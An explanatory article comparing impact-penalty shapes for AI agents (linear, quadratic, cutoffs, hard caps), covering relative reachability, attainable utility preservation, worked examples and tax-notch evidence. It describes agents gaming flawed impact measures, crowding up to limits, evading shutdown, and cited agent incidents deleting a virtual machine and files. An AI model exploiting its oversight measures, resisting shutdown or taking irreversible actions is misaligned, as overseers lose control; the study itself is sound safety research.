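# Smooth and Convex Impact Penalties versus Step-Function Cutoffs

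## What an impact penalty is and how its shape can vary

An impact penalty is a deduction from an AI agent's score that discourages side effects, which are changes to the world that the agent's task did not require. Researchers developed the idea mainly for reinforcement learning, a method in which an agent learns by trial and error to maximize a numerical reward. The reward describes the task, such as reaching the far side of a room or filtering spam. If the designer leaves something out of the reward, the agent has no reason to avoid damaging it.

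An impact penalty combines an impact measure, which gives each plan or action a number for how much it changes the world, with a penalty shape, which turns that number into a deduction. The deduction can rise with every unit of impact, or it can stay at zero up to a limit and become prohibitive beyond it. Most of the literature is about the measure, although changing only the shape can change what the agent does.

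### Why penalize change in general

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), Amodei, Olah and colleagues imagined a robot that has to move a box across a room with a vase of water in its path. If the reward covers only the box, the robot will probably knock the vase over. The designer can add a penalty for that, but the robot might also short out an electrical socket or damage the walls, and the designer can't foresee and penalize every such harm. In *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (2015), Armstrong and Levinstein had already argued that the list of harms to rule out grows with the power of the agent. For example, shutting down the entire internet is one way to filter spam, but a designer needs to rule it out only if the agent is very capable.

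An impact penalty discourages change in general instead of relying on a list of specific side effects. It assumes that unplanned changes are bad on average. Amodei and colleagues argued that the current state of things may already reflect what people want, so a disruption is more likely to make things worse than better. But impact is only a proxy for harm, and in a particular case it can be a poor one. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) describes a chemical plant whose controller is penalized for the mass of waste it releases. The controller may choose a reaction that releases little waste, most of it toxic, over one that releases more waste but does no harm.

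A further difficulty is that some tasks require damage. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) gives two examples. In one, an agent has to get from point A to point B as quickly as possible, and a vase on the shortest path will break if the agent walks into it. In the other, an agent has to make an omelette, which requires breaking eggs. Both agents would do something irreversible by default, but the designer wants to prevent only the breaking of the vase.

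A flat prohibition on irreversible change stops an agent from breaking a vase, but it also stops the agent from breaking eggs to make an omelette, however much reward the omelette carries. Krakovna and colleagues therefore preferred a penalty that the agent can weigh against its reward. Walking around the vase takes only a little longer than the shortcut, so even a modest penalty for breaking it outweighs the time saved. The reward for the omelette far exceeds the penalty for breaking the eggs, so the agent makes it. A looser prohibition could allow a certain amount of irreversible change, but if breaking a vase and breaking a few eggs measure about the same, any limit that allows the eggs to be broken also allows the vase to be broken.

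Agents now in use cause harmful side effects. In *TheMCPCompany* (2025), a test of agents that work through software tools, GPT-5 mistakenly deleted a virtual machine during a cloud-administration task, and the deletion could not be undone. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) classified 207 incidents and exploits involving agents and computer files. Overwriting made up 44% of the operations and deletion 39%, and 42% of the reports involved harm outside the project the agent was working on. These are shares of known failures, so they don't measure how often agents fail, but they do show how hard it would be to list every side effect an agent should avoid.

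### The four parts of a penalty

Lindner and colleagues wrote the agent's reward as the designer's reward minus λ·d, where d is the distance between the actual state of the world and a reference state, and λ is a constant. That leaves a designer with three choices: the reference state, the way to measure distance from it, and the constant. Shape isn't among them, because multiplying d by a constant already settles it. Armstrong and Levinstein's formula, a utility minus a constant times a penalty for impact, is linear in the same way. Comparing shapes requires a fourth choice, and the general form becomes

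score = u − f(I)

where u is the utility of a plan according to the task, I is its measured impact and f is the penalty shape.

The **baseline** is the state of the world against which the designer measures change. The agent's starting state is the obvious choice, but it makes the penalty count changes that would have happened without the agent. Krakovna and colleagues simulated a sushi restaurant in which a conveyor belt carries a dish towards a hungry customer. With the starting state as the baseline, the relative reachability and attainable utility penalties led the agent to take the dish off the belt, because the customer eating it would be an irreversible change.

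A penalty that compares the world with how it would look if the agent had never acted can give the agent a reason to undo its own work. Suppose an agent is rewarded for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt. Without the agent the vase would have broken, so the intact vase counts as a deviation, and the agent can collect its reward and then put the vase back on the belt to lower its penalty. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced the stepwise inaction baseline, which compares each action with doing nothing at that step. Each action then incurs its penalty once, when the agent takes it, and undoing the rescue doesn't reduce that penalty. To catch delayed effects, such as a vase that breaks two steps after the agent puts it on a belt, the designer has to project the results of both acting and doing nothing forward in time.

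Doing nothing isn't always harmless, either. For an agent that is driving a car on a winding road, the inaction baseline is a crash.

The **measure of deviation** is the rule for calculating how far the actual state is from the baseline. Relative reachability and attainable utility preservation are two such rules.

**Shape.** The shape f determines how the deduction depends on the number.

The **scale** of an impact penalty sets how much impact a given amount of utility can justify. The impact allowance R expresses the scale, and a larger R permits more impact. The penalty weight, which Lindner and colleagues write as λ and Krakovna and colleagues write as β, is the inverse of R. Finding a good value for the scale is a separate problem.

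### Relative reachability and attainable utility preservation

Relative reachability (RR) charges the agent for making states of the world harder to reach than they would be under the baseline. Reachability itself needs a definition. For two states s and x,

reach(s; x) = the maximum, over all policies, of E[γᴺ]

where a policy is a rule for choosing actions, N is the number of steps the agent takes to get from s to x, E is the average over chance, and γ is a discount factor no greater than 1. If x is permanently out of reach, the value is 0. With γ = 1 it is the best available probability of ever arriving, so only irreversible losses register. With γ = 0.99, a state exactly ten steps away has a reachability of about 0.90, and a change that merely makes the journey longer registers as well.

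Let s now be the state the agent has brought about, s′ the baseline state at the same moment, and |S| the number of possible states. Then

RR(s; s′) = (1/|S|) · Σ max(reach(s′; x) − reach(s; x), 0)

with the sum running over every state x. The max replaces each negative difference with zero, so a state that has become easier to reach neither costs anything nor offsets a loss elsewhere. The result is the average loss of reachability.

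Krakovna and colleagues wanted an average because a simpler measure, the difficulty of returning to the baseline state, reaches its maximum after any irreversible act. Once the agent has broken one vase, breaking ninety-nine more adds no penalty. Under RR, each further vase adds to the penalty. Suppose an agent can move freely around a room of vases, each either intact or broken for good, and take γ = 1. Breaking one vase makes half of all the combinations unreachable, a deviation of 0.5. Breaking a second brings the deviation to 0.75, so it adds half as much as the first. That reduction comes from the measure alone, so a penalty can be exactly linear in measured deviation without being linear in the number of broken vases.

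Attainable utility preservation (AUP) replaces states with goals. The designer picks a set G of auxiliary reward functions, each describing some other goal the agent might have had, and the measure tracks how well the agent could now pursue them. In the form that Krakovna and colleagues gave it,

AU(s; s′) = (1/|G|) · Σ |V(s′; g) − V(s; g)|

where the sum runs over every goal g in G, |G| is the number of goals, and V(s; g) is the largest discounted total of g's reward that the agent could collect starting from s. The vertical bars around the difference mean absolute value, so gains count as much as losses. If three goals have attainable values of 1.0, 0.8 and 0.6 under the baseline and 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 after the agent acts, the changes are 0.3, 0 and 0.3, and the average is 0.2. Counting losses alone would give 0.1.

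The original version in Turner and colleagues' paper calculates the penalty differently. It adds up the absolute changes between taking an action and doing nothing, divides by a normalizing quantity (for instance, the total value attainable after doing nothing) and multiplies by λ. The auxiliary goals need not resemble anything people care about, and the paper's experiments used randomly drawn ones. The idea is that an agent that keeps its options open for many arbitrary goals will probably keep them open for the right one.

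Turner and colleagues penalized gains in an agent's capability as well as losses because they were concerned about shutdown. If doing nothing would lead to someone switching the agent off, then hiding in the factory raises its attainable values compared with the baseline, and a measure of losses alone would not penalize that. Krakovna and colleagues pointed out that penalizing gains can also discourage changes people would welcome.

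### Linear, quadratic, cutoff and cap

A linear penalty, f(I) = I/R, adds the same amount, 1/R, for each unit of impact. A quadratic penalty, f(I) = (I/R)², adds almost nothing for the first units and more for each further unit. The quadratic penalty is smaller than the linear one for every impact between 0 and R, equal to it at R, and larger beyond R. Both are graded penalties, meaning they rise continuously with impact.

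A cutoff is zero for every impact up to a limit T and a fixed height M for every impact above it. The range from 0 to T is its free zone. A hard cap forbids every plan with an impact above T, however much utility the plan would produce. A cutoff acts as a hard cap if M is larger than any gain the agent could get by crossing the limit, and a finite M can guarantee that only if utility is bounded. Armstrong and Levinstein similarly bounded the utility in their formula to keep the agent from accepting a huge penalty in exchange for a huge gain.

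As originally published, AUP and RR are linear penalties. Each multiplies a measured deviation by a constant, so doubling the deviation doubles the deduction. The deviation measure itself has a corner at zero, where a change in a single attainable value or reachability switches from a gain to a loss. AUP takes the absolute value of the change, so gains and losses both count in proportion to their size. RR uses a max that counts losses in proportion to their size and ignores gains. Krakovna and colleagues also use the letter f, but for this inner function, which acts on each difference before averaging, whereas the penalty shape acts on the total afterwards.

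Both functions are continuous, meaning they have no jumps, and convex, meaning a straight line between two points on the graph never passes below the graph. Neither is smooth, because the slope changes abruptly at zero. They are also not strictly convex, because along a straight stretch each extra unit of impact adds the same penalty, rather than more than the last. The corner at zero matters mostly for very small effects, because they are penalized at the full rate from the start. "Smooth and convex" therefore accurately describes a quadratic penalty but only loosely describes AUP and RR.

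An example with invented numbers shows how much the shape can matter. An agent can choose among five plans. Utility is the agent's score on the task as the designer wrote it, which is why the catastrophic plan has the highest utility. R is 10 for the graded penalties, and T is 10 for the cap.

| Plan | Impact | Utility | Score under linear I/10 | Score under quadratic (I/10)² | Score under hard cap at 10 |
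|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A, careful | 1 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| B, thorough | 4 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.54 | 0.70 |
| C, extreme | 9 | 0.80 | −0.10 | −0.01 | 0.80 |
| K, catastrophic | 100 | 1.00 | −9.00 | −99.00 | forbidden |

With no penalty, the agent carries out K. It instead chooses A under the linear penalty, B under the quadratic penalty and C under the hard cap. A cutoff at 10 would give the same result as the hard cap if its penalty M were above 0.20, the amount by which K's utility exceeds C's. If M were 0.10, the agent would carry out K and incur the penalty, for a net score of 0.90.

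The penalties lead to different choices because they increase by different amounts at each step. Moving from A to B adds 0.20 of utility and three units of impact. The linear penalty increases by 0.30, so the agent stays at A, while the quadratic penalty increases by only 0.15, so the agent moves to B. Moving from B to C adds only 0.10 of utility, while the linear penalty increases by 0.50 and the quadratic by 0.65. The hard cap adds no penalty for either step because B and C are both inside the free zone.

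## How an agent behaves under a cutoff

A cutoff adds no penalty to any plan below the limit, so the agent ranks those plans by utility alone. It therefore chose C from the table of five plans, and it would still choose C if C's impact were 9.99. If two plans below the limit have the same utility, the agent has no reason to prefer the one that does less damage.

The boundary incentive is the agent's reason to use up all the impact that a cutoff leaves free and to stop just below the limit. Let U(x) be the highest utility the agent can get from any plan with an impact of x or less. Raising x adds plans and removes none, so U(x) can't fall. Under a hard cap at T, the agent gets U(T). If U is still rising as x approaches T, the best permitted plan lies close to the limit. This can happen even if the agent gains nothing from impact itself, as long as being allowed more impact helps it do the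 task.

The incentive would disappear if utility levelled off early, for instance if an agent could finish its task perfectly with an impact of 3. Such tasks are harder to write than they look. Arbital's *Mild optimization*, a page on a wiki with many AI alignment articles, considers an agent that gets a utility of 1 if at least one car has been painted pink and 0 otherwise. The agent can never be certain of success, so it ranks a plan with a 0.9999 chance above a plan with a 0.999 chance. Suppose a second coat of paint and a few spare cars would provide that improvement and raise the impact from 3 to 9.9. Under a cutoff at 10, the agent accepts 6.9 more units of impact for a gain of 0.0009 in expected utility. Under the linear penalty I/10, the same precautions would increase the penalty by 0.69.

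### A limit in the wrong place

Suppose the designer sets T at 10 but serious harm begins at an impact of 8. The agent chooses plan C, which has an impact of 9 and therefore does serious harm, and receives no deduction. Had the designer set T at 8, the agent would have chosen plan B and given up only 0.10 of utility.

A designer might set the cutoff T at 10 when it should be 8. Few of the agent's possible plans may have an impact between 8 and 10, so an agent that picked permitted plans at random might seldom choose one. An optimizing agent chooses one whenever it is the best permitted plan, which is likely because the agent has an incentive to go right up to the cutoff. If the agent can choose from a fine enough range of plans, the two-unit error in T raises its impact by about two units.

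One remedy is to set T well below the best guess of where harm begins. The agent will still go up to the limit, but this is safe as long as the margin is larger than the error in the guess. The size of the margin should depend on how uncertain the designer is about the guess. If the limit applies to each action separately, the designer also needs a rule for total impact, because many small actions that each stay below the limit can add up to harm.

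### How high the penalty has to be

If M is low, the agent can gain more utility by exceeding the limit than it loses to the penalty, as when it accepted a penalty of 0.10 to carry out K. To prevent this, M has to be greater than the difference between the highest utility available overall and the highest available below the limit.

In practice, the designer can't calculate that difference, because the agent may find plans that nobody thought of. But if utility is bounded between 0 and 1, any penalty M above 1 is larger than the most the agent could gain from a plan that is certain to cross the cutoff.

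When M is too low, the agent also has no reason to keep its impact close to the limit. For example, with M = 0.10, a plan J with an impact of 11 and a utility of 0.95 scores 0.85, while K scores 0.90. The agent prefers K, although J barely exceeds the limit and K exceeds it by 90 units, because both plans incur the same penalty.

Arbital's *Low impact* describes a more general form of this failure. If every available action already has the maximum penalty, the penalty no longer affects which one the agent chooses. A badly chosen measure could cause this. For example, a measure that counts every causal influence would assign the same maximum impact to every action, since even a twitch of the thumb very slightly disturbs matter across the galaxy. Similarly, if any action will eventually rearrange the whole atmosphere, causing a hurricane on purpose may add nothing to the measured impact.

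A cutoff is vulnerable to such a flaw because the penalty reaches its maximum as soon as impact passes T. Suppose the flaw adds 20 units to the measured impact of every plan except doing nothing. M = 0.50 was enough to keep the agent at C before, but now C scores 0.30 and K scores 0.50, so the agent chooses K. If M is above 1, the agent does nothing. Arbital's concern was that the change might come late. An agent with a crude model of the world might calculate that most of its actions affect very little, and behave well in training. With a better model, it might calculate that all of its actions affect everything.

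### Uncertain outcomes

So far the agent has known each plan's exact impact. If the actual impact instead varies around the planned figure according to a normal distribution (the bell curve), the agent subtracts M times the chance of crossing the limit from the plan's score. Plan C has a planned impact of 9, one unit below the limit. With a standard deviation of 1, its chance of crossing is 15.9%. With M = 1, C's expected score falls from 0.80 to 0.64, and the agent chooses B instead.

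| Plan | Score with no uncertainty | Score at standard deviation 0.5 | Score at standard deviation 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, impact 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| B, impact 4 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| C, impact 9 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.64 |
| K, impact 100 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

At a standard deviation of 0.5, the limit is two standard deviations from C instead of one. The chance of crossing drops to 2.3%, C scores 0.78, and the agent chooses it again. The agent switches between B and C at a standard deviation of about 0.78.

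When an agent is uncertain about its impact, its expected penalty rises gradually as the planned impact approaches the cutoff. With M = 1, a cutoff of 10 and a standard deviation of 1, the expected penalty is about 0.001 for a planned impact of 7, 0.02 at 8, 0.16 at 9 and 0.50 at 10. An agent that predicts its impact badly therefore stays further from the cutoff than one that predicts well, for which the expected penalty rises more steeply near the cutoff.

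The size of that distance can be worked out. Suppose the agent can choose any planned impact, and that each extra unit brings k more utility. It moves towards the limit until one more unit would add as much expected penalty as utility:

k = (M/σ) · φ(m/σ)

where σ is the standard deviation, m is the distance the agent leaves between its planned impact and T, and φ is the height of the standard bell curve. Moving from B to C gains 0.10 of utility over five units, so take k = 0.02. With M = 1 and σ = 1, the agent leaves a distance of 2.45 and plans for an impact of 7.55. At σ = 0.5 it plans for 8.64, and at σ = 0.1 for 9.67.

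If the danger point is again 8, the actual impact exceeds it about a third of the time at σ = 1 and about 90% of the time at σ = 0.5. Over the same change, the chance of crossing the limit of 10 falls from 0.7% to 0.3%, so the agent has become safer by the designer's measure. Better prediction helps if T is in the right place, but it makes serious harm more likely if T is too high.

The distance grows slowly with M. At σ = 1, raising M from 1 to 100 increases the distance from 2.45 to 3.90. The calculation assumes that the agent knows its own uncertainty. If it believes σ is 0.5 when the true value is 1, it chooses C because it expects 0.78, but it gets 0.64 on average.

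M must be larger to deter plans that only rarely cause disaster. Suppose a plan with a utility of 0.80 has an impact of 4 in 95 cases out of 100 and an impact of 100 in the other five. With M = 1 it scores 0.75, which is more than B's 0.70, so the agent accepts a 5% chance of catastrophe over a safe plan that is almost as good. To deter it, M has to exceed the gain over B divided by the probability of catastrophe, or 0.10/0.05 = 2. If that probability were 1%, M would have to exceed 10. Making M larger than any possible gain is therefore sufficient only when the agent is certain to cross the cutoff.

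A hard cap has the same problem, because the designer has to say what it forbids when the outcome is uncertain. A cap that forbids any chance of exceeding 10 would rule out every plan, since a bell curve never reaches zero and even plan A has a tiny chance of exceeding 10. A cap on average impact would permit the gamble with the one-in-twenty catastrophe, because its average impact is 8.8, below the limit. A cap on the probability of exceeding 10, say at 1%, would forbid the gamble and allow plan B, but the designer would have to choose that probability as well as the limit.

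If the agent can change its plan partway through, the cutoff also stops restraining it once its impact passes T. Suppose the agent is carrying out C and by bad luck its impact reaches 10.5. Every way of continuing now includes the same deduction M, so M no longer affects the choice, however large it is, and the agent switches to K if K is still possible. The designer would need a separate rule, such as shutting the agent down as soon as its measured impact passes T.

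### The case for a cutoff

A cutoff does have advantages, and the simplest is that it doesn't penalize small effects. Suppose a minor chore has a utility of 0.05 and an impact of 1. Under the linear penalty I/10 it scores −0.05, so the agent leaves it undone. Under a cutoff at 10 it scores 0.05, so the agent does it. Under a hard cap, the agent's choice also doesn't depend on the units of utility. If the designer multiplies every utility in the table by 100, the agent still chooses C.

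A subtler advantage is that the agent need not work so hard to reduce its impact. Arbital's page on mild optimization describes an agent that paints one car pink while driving its impact as close to zero as possible. The aim is to put no pressure on the agent to search through strange plans for a way to "decrease the twentieth decimal place of the impact". *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI*, a companion page that Eliezer Yudkowsky published in March 2016, describes the same worry in nearly the same words. Yudkowsky hoped instead for an agent that keeps its impact small and, once that is going fairly well, stops trying to reduce it further.

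Any impact measure may have flaws, and an agent that searches hard for lower numbers will tend to find plans where the number is low for the wrong reason. *Low impact* gives the example of an agent that cures cancer but might act to keep the annual number of deaths unchanged, because a drop in deaths counts as a change. In another example, an agent that paints cars might interfere with people's eyesight so that nobody notices. Every such trick raises the agent's score a little under a graded penalty, but under a cutoff, an agent whose plan has a known impact of 4, already below the limit, gains nothing by reducing it to 3.

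This advantage holds fully only when the agent knows its impact. Under uncertainty, the argument about 0.999 and 0.9999 applies to staying under the limit as well as to painting the car, and a perfect optimizer will always take a slightly smaller chance of crossing if it gives up nothing else to get it. But at an impact of 4 and a standard deviation of 1, the chance of crossing is about one in a billion, so with M = 1 the agent can gain at most a billionth of a point by reducing it. Under a linear penalty of I/10, the agent gains 0.1 points for every unit of impact it removes, wherever it starts.

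An agent under a cutoff still has a reason to exploit flaws in the impact measure for plans above the limit. If it found a way to make K register as 9.9 instead of 100, it would score 1.00 instead of 0.80. The cutoff is also the easiest of the three shapes to fool in this example. The agent will choose K under the hard cap once a flaw brings K's measured impact down to 10, but the measured impact has to fall below 6.8 under the quadratic penalty and below 6 under the linear one. A cutoff therefore removes the reason to exploit small flaws for small gains, but a large flaw that hides a catastrophe does more damage.

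A finite cutoff also helps keep remote possibilities from dominating the agent's decisions. *Low impact* warns that if a penalty grows faster than the probability of the scenario shrinks, the agent will spend all its effort on such possibilities. For a one-in-a-million chance of an impact of 100,000, the quadratic penalty (I/10)² gives an expected penalty of 100, far more than any task in the table is worth. A cutoff with M = 1 gives an expected penalty of one millionth. The agent can therefore still do its work, but it treats that scenario as no worse than a one-in-a-million chance of an impact of 11.

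### Bunching below tax notches

People face cutoffs too, and tax records show how some of them respond. A standard income tax applies a higher rate only to the income above a threshold. In Pakistan from 2006 to 2008, the rate for each bracket applied to a self-employed person's entire income. Someone whose income passed 300,000 rupees owed another 2.5% on all of it, a jump of about 7,500 rupees, which economists call a notch. A person who earned slightly more than 300,000 could have kept more money and had more free time by earning exactly 300,000.

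Kleven and Waseem (2012), in *Behavioral Responses to Notches*, studied all the personal income tax returns filed for those years, about a million a year. They fitted a smooth curve to the number of taxpayers at incomes away from the notches and used it to estimate how many people would have been at each income without the notches. Since notches fall on round numbers and many people report round numbers anyway, they also looked separately at self-employed people who didn't report whole thousands. For each notch above the three lowest, the number of extra people just below it was 16 to 44 times the number expected in one narrow band of income.

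Two further results tie the bunching to the notches. Bunching was heavier at 300,000 rupees, where the rate rose by 2.5 percentage points, than at 200,000, where it rose by one. When a 2008 reform effectively replaced the notches for wage earners with changes in the rate on additional income, the bunching at the old thresholds disappeared. The notches produced a large response even from people who would barely have reacted to an ordinary change in rates. Kleven and Waseem estimated that a 10% rise in the share of each extra rupee that self-employed people kept would raise their incomes by only 1% to 3%.

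Some taxpayers stayed below the cutoff by reporting less income, not by earning less. Kleven and Waseem compared the income that wage earners declared with the wages their employers reported, and estimated that about two-thirds of the wage earners' response was real. Self-employed people had no employer to report their income and faced weak enforcement. An AI agent can likewise stay below a cutoff by having less impact or by making the measure record less of the impact it has.

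Between 50% and 80% of self-employed people and about 90% of wage earners stayed in the range just above a notch, where earning less would have left them better off. The published version of the study, *Using notches to uncover optimization frictions and structural elasticities* (2013), also found that most people in this range didn't respond. People who had filed returns before made this mistake less often, which suggests that many didn't understand the tax schedule. Kleven and Waseem calculated that without such obstacles, the bunching among self-employed people would have been two to five times as large.

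An agent that calculated the score of every plan would have no such trouble, so it might bunch more sharply than the taxpayers did. But the tax records can't show whether a trained AI agent would make such calculations, whether it would learn where the limit is, or how close to the limit it would go. They do show that a sharp threshold can lead real decision-makers to cluster near it, even when most of them respond imperfectly.

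## How an agent behaves under a graded penalty

Under a graded penalty every extra unit of impact adds to the deduction, so the agent has no free zone to use up. It raises its impact only as long as the extra utility exceeds the extra penalty. Let U(x) again be the highest utility available at an impact of x or less. If utility rises smoothly with impact, the agent stops where

U′(x) = f′(x)

where U′(x) is the rate at which utility rises with impact and f′(x) is the rate at which the penalty rises.

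For a linear penalty, that rate is 1/R at every level of impact. For a quadratic penalty it is 2x/R², which starts at zero and grows with impact. Suppose U(x) = 1 − e^(−x/4), which rises quickly at first and then levels off. With R = 10, the agent stops at an impact of 3.7 under the linear penalty and 4.3 under the quadratic one, but uses all 10 units under a hard cap at 10.

If the same task were worth half as much, the agent would stop at 0.9 under the linear penalty and 3.0 under the quadratic one, but it would still go to 10 under the hard cap. An agent under a graded penalty therefore does less damage when the task is worth less.

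A graded penalty also restrains an agent whose impact is already too high. Under a step-function cutoff, an agent that has passed the cutoff by bad luck, at an impact of 10.5, incurs no further penalty by switching to the catastrophic plan K. Under a graded penalty, raising the impact from 10.5 to 100 increases the deduction by 8.95 if the penalty is I/10, and by about 99 if it is (I/10)². Both increases exceed K's utility of 1.00, so the agent doesn't switch.

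An agent facing a cutoff with M = 1 accepted the gamble with a one-in-twenty chance of catastrophe, but agents facing the linear or quadratic penalty refuse it. The expected deduction is 0.88 under the linear penalty and 5.15 under the quadratic one, both more than the plan's utility of 0.80. The expected linear penalty depends only on the average impact, 8.8, so it would be the same for a plan that was certain to have that impact. The quadratic penalty for such a plan would be 0.77, so nearly all of the 5.15 comes from the small chance of a very large impact.

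### From a linear penalty to a hard cap

The linear and quadratic penalties belong to the family (I/10)^p, where a larger p makes the penalty flatter at low impacts and steeper near 10. Every penalty in the family is continuous, and those with a whole-number p have no corners above zero impact. The scores for plans A, B and C, with impacts of 1, 4 and 9, are as follows.

| p | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C | Agent's choice |
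|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.400 | 0.300 | −0.100 | A |
| 2 | 0.490 | 0.540 | −0.010 | B |
| 5 | 0.500 | 0.690 | 0.210 | B |
| 21 | 0.500 | 0.700 | 0.691 | B |
| 22 | 0.500 | 0.700 | 0.702 | C |
| 100 | 0.500 | 0.700 | 0.800 | C |

K scores −9 at p = 1 and far lower at every higher power. For whole values of p from 2 to 21, the agent chooses B. From 22 upwards it chooses C, as it would under a hard cap at 10. At p = 22 the penalty for C has fallen to 0.098, slightly less than C's 0.10 utility advantage over B.

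As p grows, the penalty approaches zero for any impact below 10 and infinity for any impact above it. To see how quickly the boundary incentive returns, suppose that the agent can choose any impact and that each extra unit brings k more utility. For p above 1, the marginal rule gives

x = 10 · (10k/p)^(1/(p − 1))

With k = 0.02, the agent stops at an impact of 1.0 when p is 2, 4.5 when p is 5, 6.5 when p is 10, 8.0 when p is 22 and 9.4 when p is 100. If serious harm begins at an impact of 8, the agent causes it once p reaches 23, even though the penalty is smooth there.

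A high exponent also makes the agent less sensitive to what the task is worth. Doubling k to 0.04 doubles the agent's impact under the quadratic penalty, from 1 to 2. At p = 100, the same change raises the impact only from 9.39 to 9.46. The agent is close to the limit at both values of k, so smoothing a cutoff does little to remove the boundary incentive unless the penalty starts to rise well before the limit.

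### What happens as the allowance grows

A designer who doesn't know the right impact allowance might start with a small one and raise it. As the allowance rises, the agent goes through a different sequence of plans under a hard cap than under a linear penalty. *How Low Should Fruit Hang Before We Pick It?* (TurnTrout, 2020) compares the two. TurnTrout is the forum name of Alex Turner, first author of *Conservative Agency*. His "constrained" agent, which is under a hard cap, picks the plan with the highest utility among those with an impact of R or less, and breaks ties in favour of lower impact. His "scaled" agent, which is under a linear penalty, picks the plan with the highest value of u − I/R, where u is the plan's utility and I is its impact.

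Theorem 4 in the post gives the point at which the scaled agent changes its mind. Suppose plan a′ has more utility than plan a and also more impact. The agent prefers a′ when

R > (I(a′) − I(a)) / (u(a′) − u(a))

The right-hand side is the extra impact divided by the extra utility. For the five plans in the table at the start, the agent switches at these values:

| Change of plan | Extra impact | Extra utility | Linear penalty: R at the switch | Hard cap: limit at the switch |
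|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing to A | 1 | 0.50 | 2 | 1 |
| A to B | 3 | 0.20 | 15 | 4 |
| B to C | 5 | 0.10 | 50 | 9 |
| C to K | 91 | 0.20 | 455 | 100 |

An agent's best plan has to beat the next best plan, not just doing nothing. TurnTrout illustrates this with odd jobs. Mowing a lawn earns $20 for one hour, and a newspaper route earns $45 for four hours, or $11.25 an hour. Someone who values an hour at $10 does better to mow the lawn, even though both jobs pay more than that, because the newspaper route adds only $25 for three more hours, or about $8.33 an hour.

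Theorem 8 in the post gives the general result that once the agent has a good option, a more ambitious one needs a larger R to displace it. Plan C, for example, would beat doing nothing at R = 11.25, but it doesn't beat A until R = 26.7 or B until R = 50.

By Lemma 3, if the scaled agent chooses a plan at some value of R, the constrained agent also chooses it at some value, and the plans come up in the same order. This is because the scaled agent would have taken any other plan that offered more utility for the same impact or less. The chosen plan must therefore be the best available at its level of impact, so an agent with a hard cap set exactly there chooses it too. The same argument works for a quadratic penalty, or any other penalty that rises with impact.

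Economists and operations researchers know the general form of this result from H. Everett's *Generalized Lagrange Multiplier Method for Solving Problems of Optimum Allocation of Resources* (1963). A Lagrange multiplier acts as a penalty on each unit of a limited resource used, and 1/R is the same kind of penalty on impact. Everett showed that the method works for any set of options, including ones where utility doesn't change smoothly. He called it "fail-safe" because any solution it finds also solves a problem with a hard limit, although for some limits it may find no solution.

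By the lemma, if raising a cap step by step would lead the agent to a useful plan before any catastrophic one, raising R under a linear penalty can't lead it to a catastrophic plan before the useful one. But under the linear penalty, the agent may skip the useful plan altogether.

TurnTrout preferred scaling to constraints, mainly because scaling tends to put catastrophes at higher values of R and because it reflects diminishing returns. In the table, K arrives at 455 under the linear penalty and at 100 under the cap, but these numbers aren't directly comparable because every other plan also arrives later under the linear penalty. A fairer test is how many times larger R has to be for K than for a plan the designer would be happy with. If B is good enough, the factor is 30 under the linear penalty and 25 under the cap. If only C is good enough, it is 9 under the linear penalty and 11 under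 the cap. Scaling therefore has an advantage in some cases but not others, depending on how quickly returns diminish.

### Why the agent can jump

A continuous penalty doesn't guarantee that the agent's behaviour changes gradually. Consider four plans with these impacts and utilities:

| Plan | Impact | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Small | 1 | 0.50 |
| Middle | 50 | 0.55 |
| Large | 100 | 1.00 |

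Under a linear penalty, the agent switches from doing nothing to the small plan at R = 2. By the rule in Theorem 4, the middle plan would replace the small one at R = 980, but the large plan already replaces it at R = 198. The agent therefore never chooses the middle plan, and a designer who raised R from 190 to 200 would see the impact jump from 1 to 100 without warning.

The middle plan offers too little utility for its impact. On a graph of utility against impact, a straight line from the small plan to the large one reaches a utility of about 0.75 at an impact of 50, well above the middle plan's 0.55. A linear penalty can select only plans on the upper outline of the graph, where a string stretched over the points would touch them. *A Note on the Generalized Lagrange Multiplier Solution* proves a version of this for problems made up of yes-or-no choices. It shows that the Lagrange multiplier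 method finds an optimal solution only if that solution is an extreme point, or corner, of the region that the constraints allow.

Everett's critics saw this as a serious weakness. *A Note on the “Fail-Safe” Properties of the “Generalized Lagrange Multiplier Method”* (1965) argued that the method fails even in simple cases where only the objective has the wrong curvature. Each price gives an answer immediately, but the note found no way to combine these answers into a reasonable approximation to the solution at the limit. In the four-plan example, the linear penalty yields the small plan and the large plan, and neither resembles what an agent would do under a limit of 60.

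Would a strictly convex penalty help? It does only if it is curved enough. For the penalty (I/R)^p, the middle plan must beat the small plan and the large plan at the same value of R, which requires

2^p ≥ 10 − 9/50^p

The left side is 8 when p is 3 and 16 when p is 4, so among whole-number powers, the agent can choose the middle plan only if p is at least 4. Even at p = 4, it does so only when R is between about 106 and 120. The agent jumps from 1 to 100 at R = 141 under a quadratic penalty and at R = 126 under a cubic one.

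Under a hard cap, the agent would choose the middle plan for any limit from 50 up to just below 100. As the limit rose, the agent's impact would also jump, from 1 to 50 and then from 50 to 100, but it would never exceed the limit. If the large plan is a catastrophe and the middle plan is safe and worth having, the designer can get the middle plan with the cap but not with the linear penalty.

The jump in this example comes partly from having only four plans, but a linear penalty can produce a jump even when the agent can choose any impact. If each unit of impact always brings 0.02 of utility, the linear agent does nothing while R is below 50 and has as much impact as it can once R passes 50. The quadratic agent stops at an impact of 0.01R², which grows smoothly with R. Under a linear penalty, impact grows gradually with R only if each extra unit of impact brings gradually less utility.

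### When a large enough utility outbids the penalty

In the comments on the post, Donald Hobson objected to scaling. Suppose an agent finds a plan with an impact of 10^50 and a utility of 10^1000. He said he wouldn't want the agent to carry it out, since it probably involves taking over the universe. Under a linear penalty with R = 10, the deduction is 10^49, negligible next to the utility. R would have to be below 10^−950 to prevent the plan, and the agent would then never do anything useful. Hobson concluded that a constraint is better than a scaling factor.

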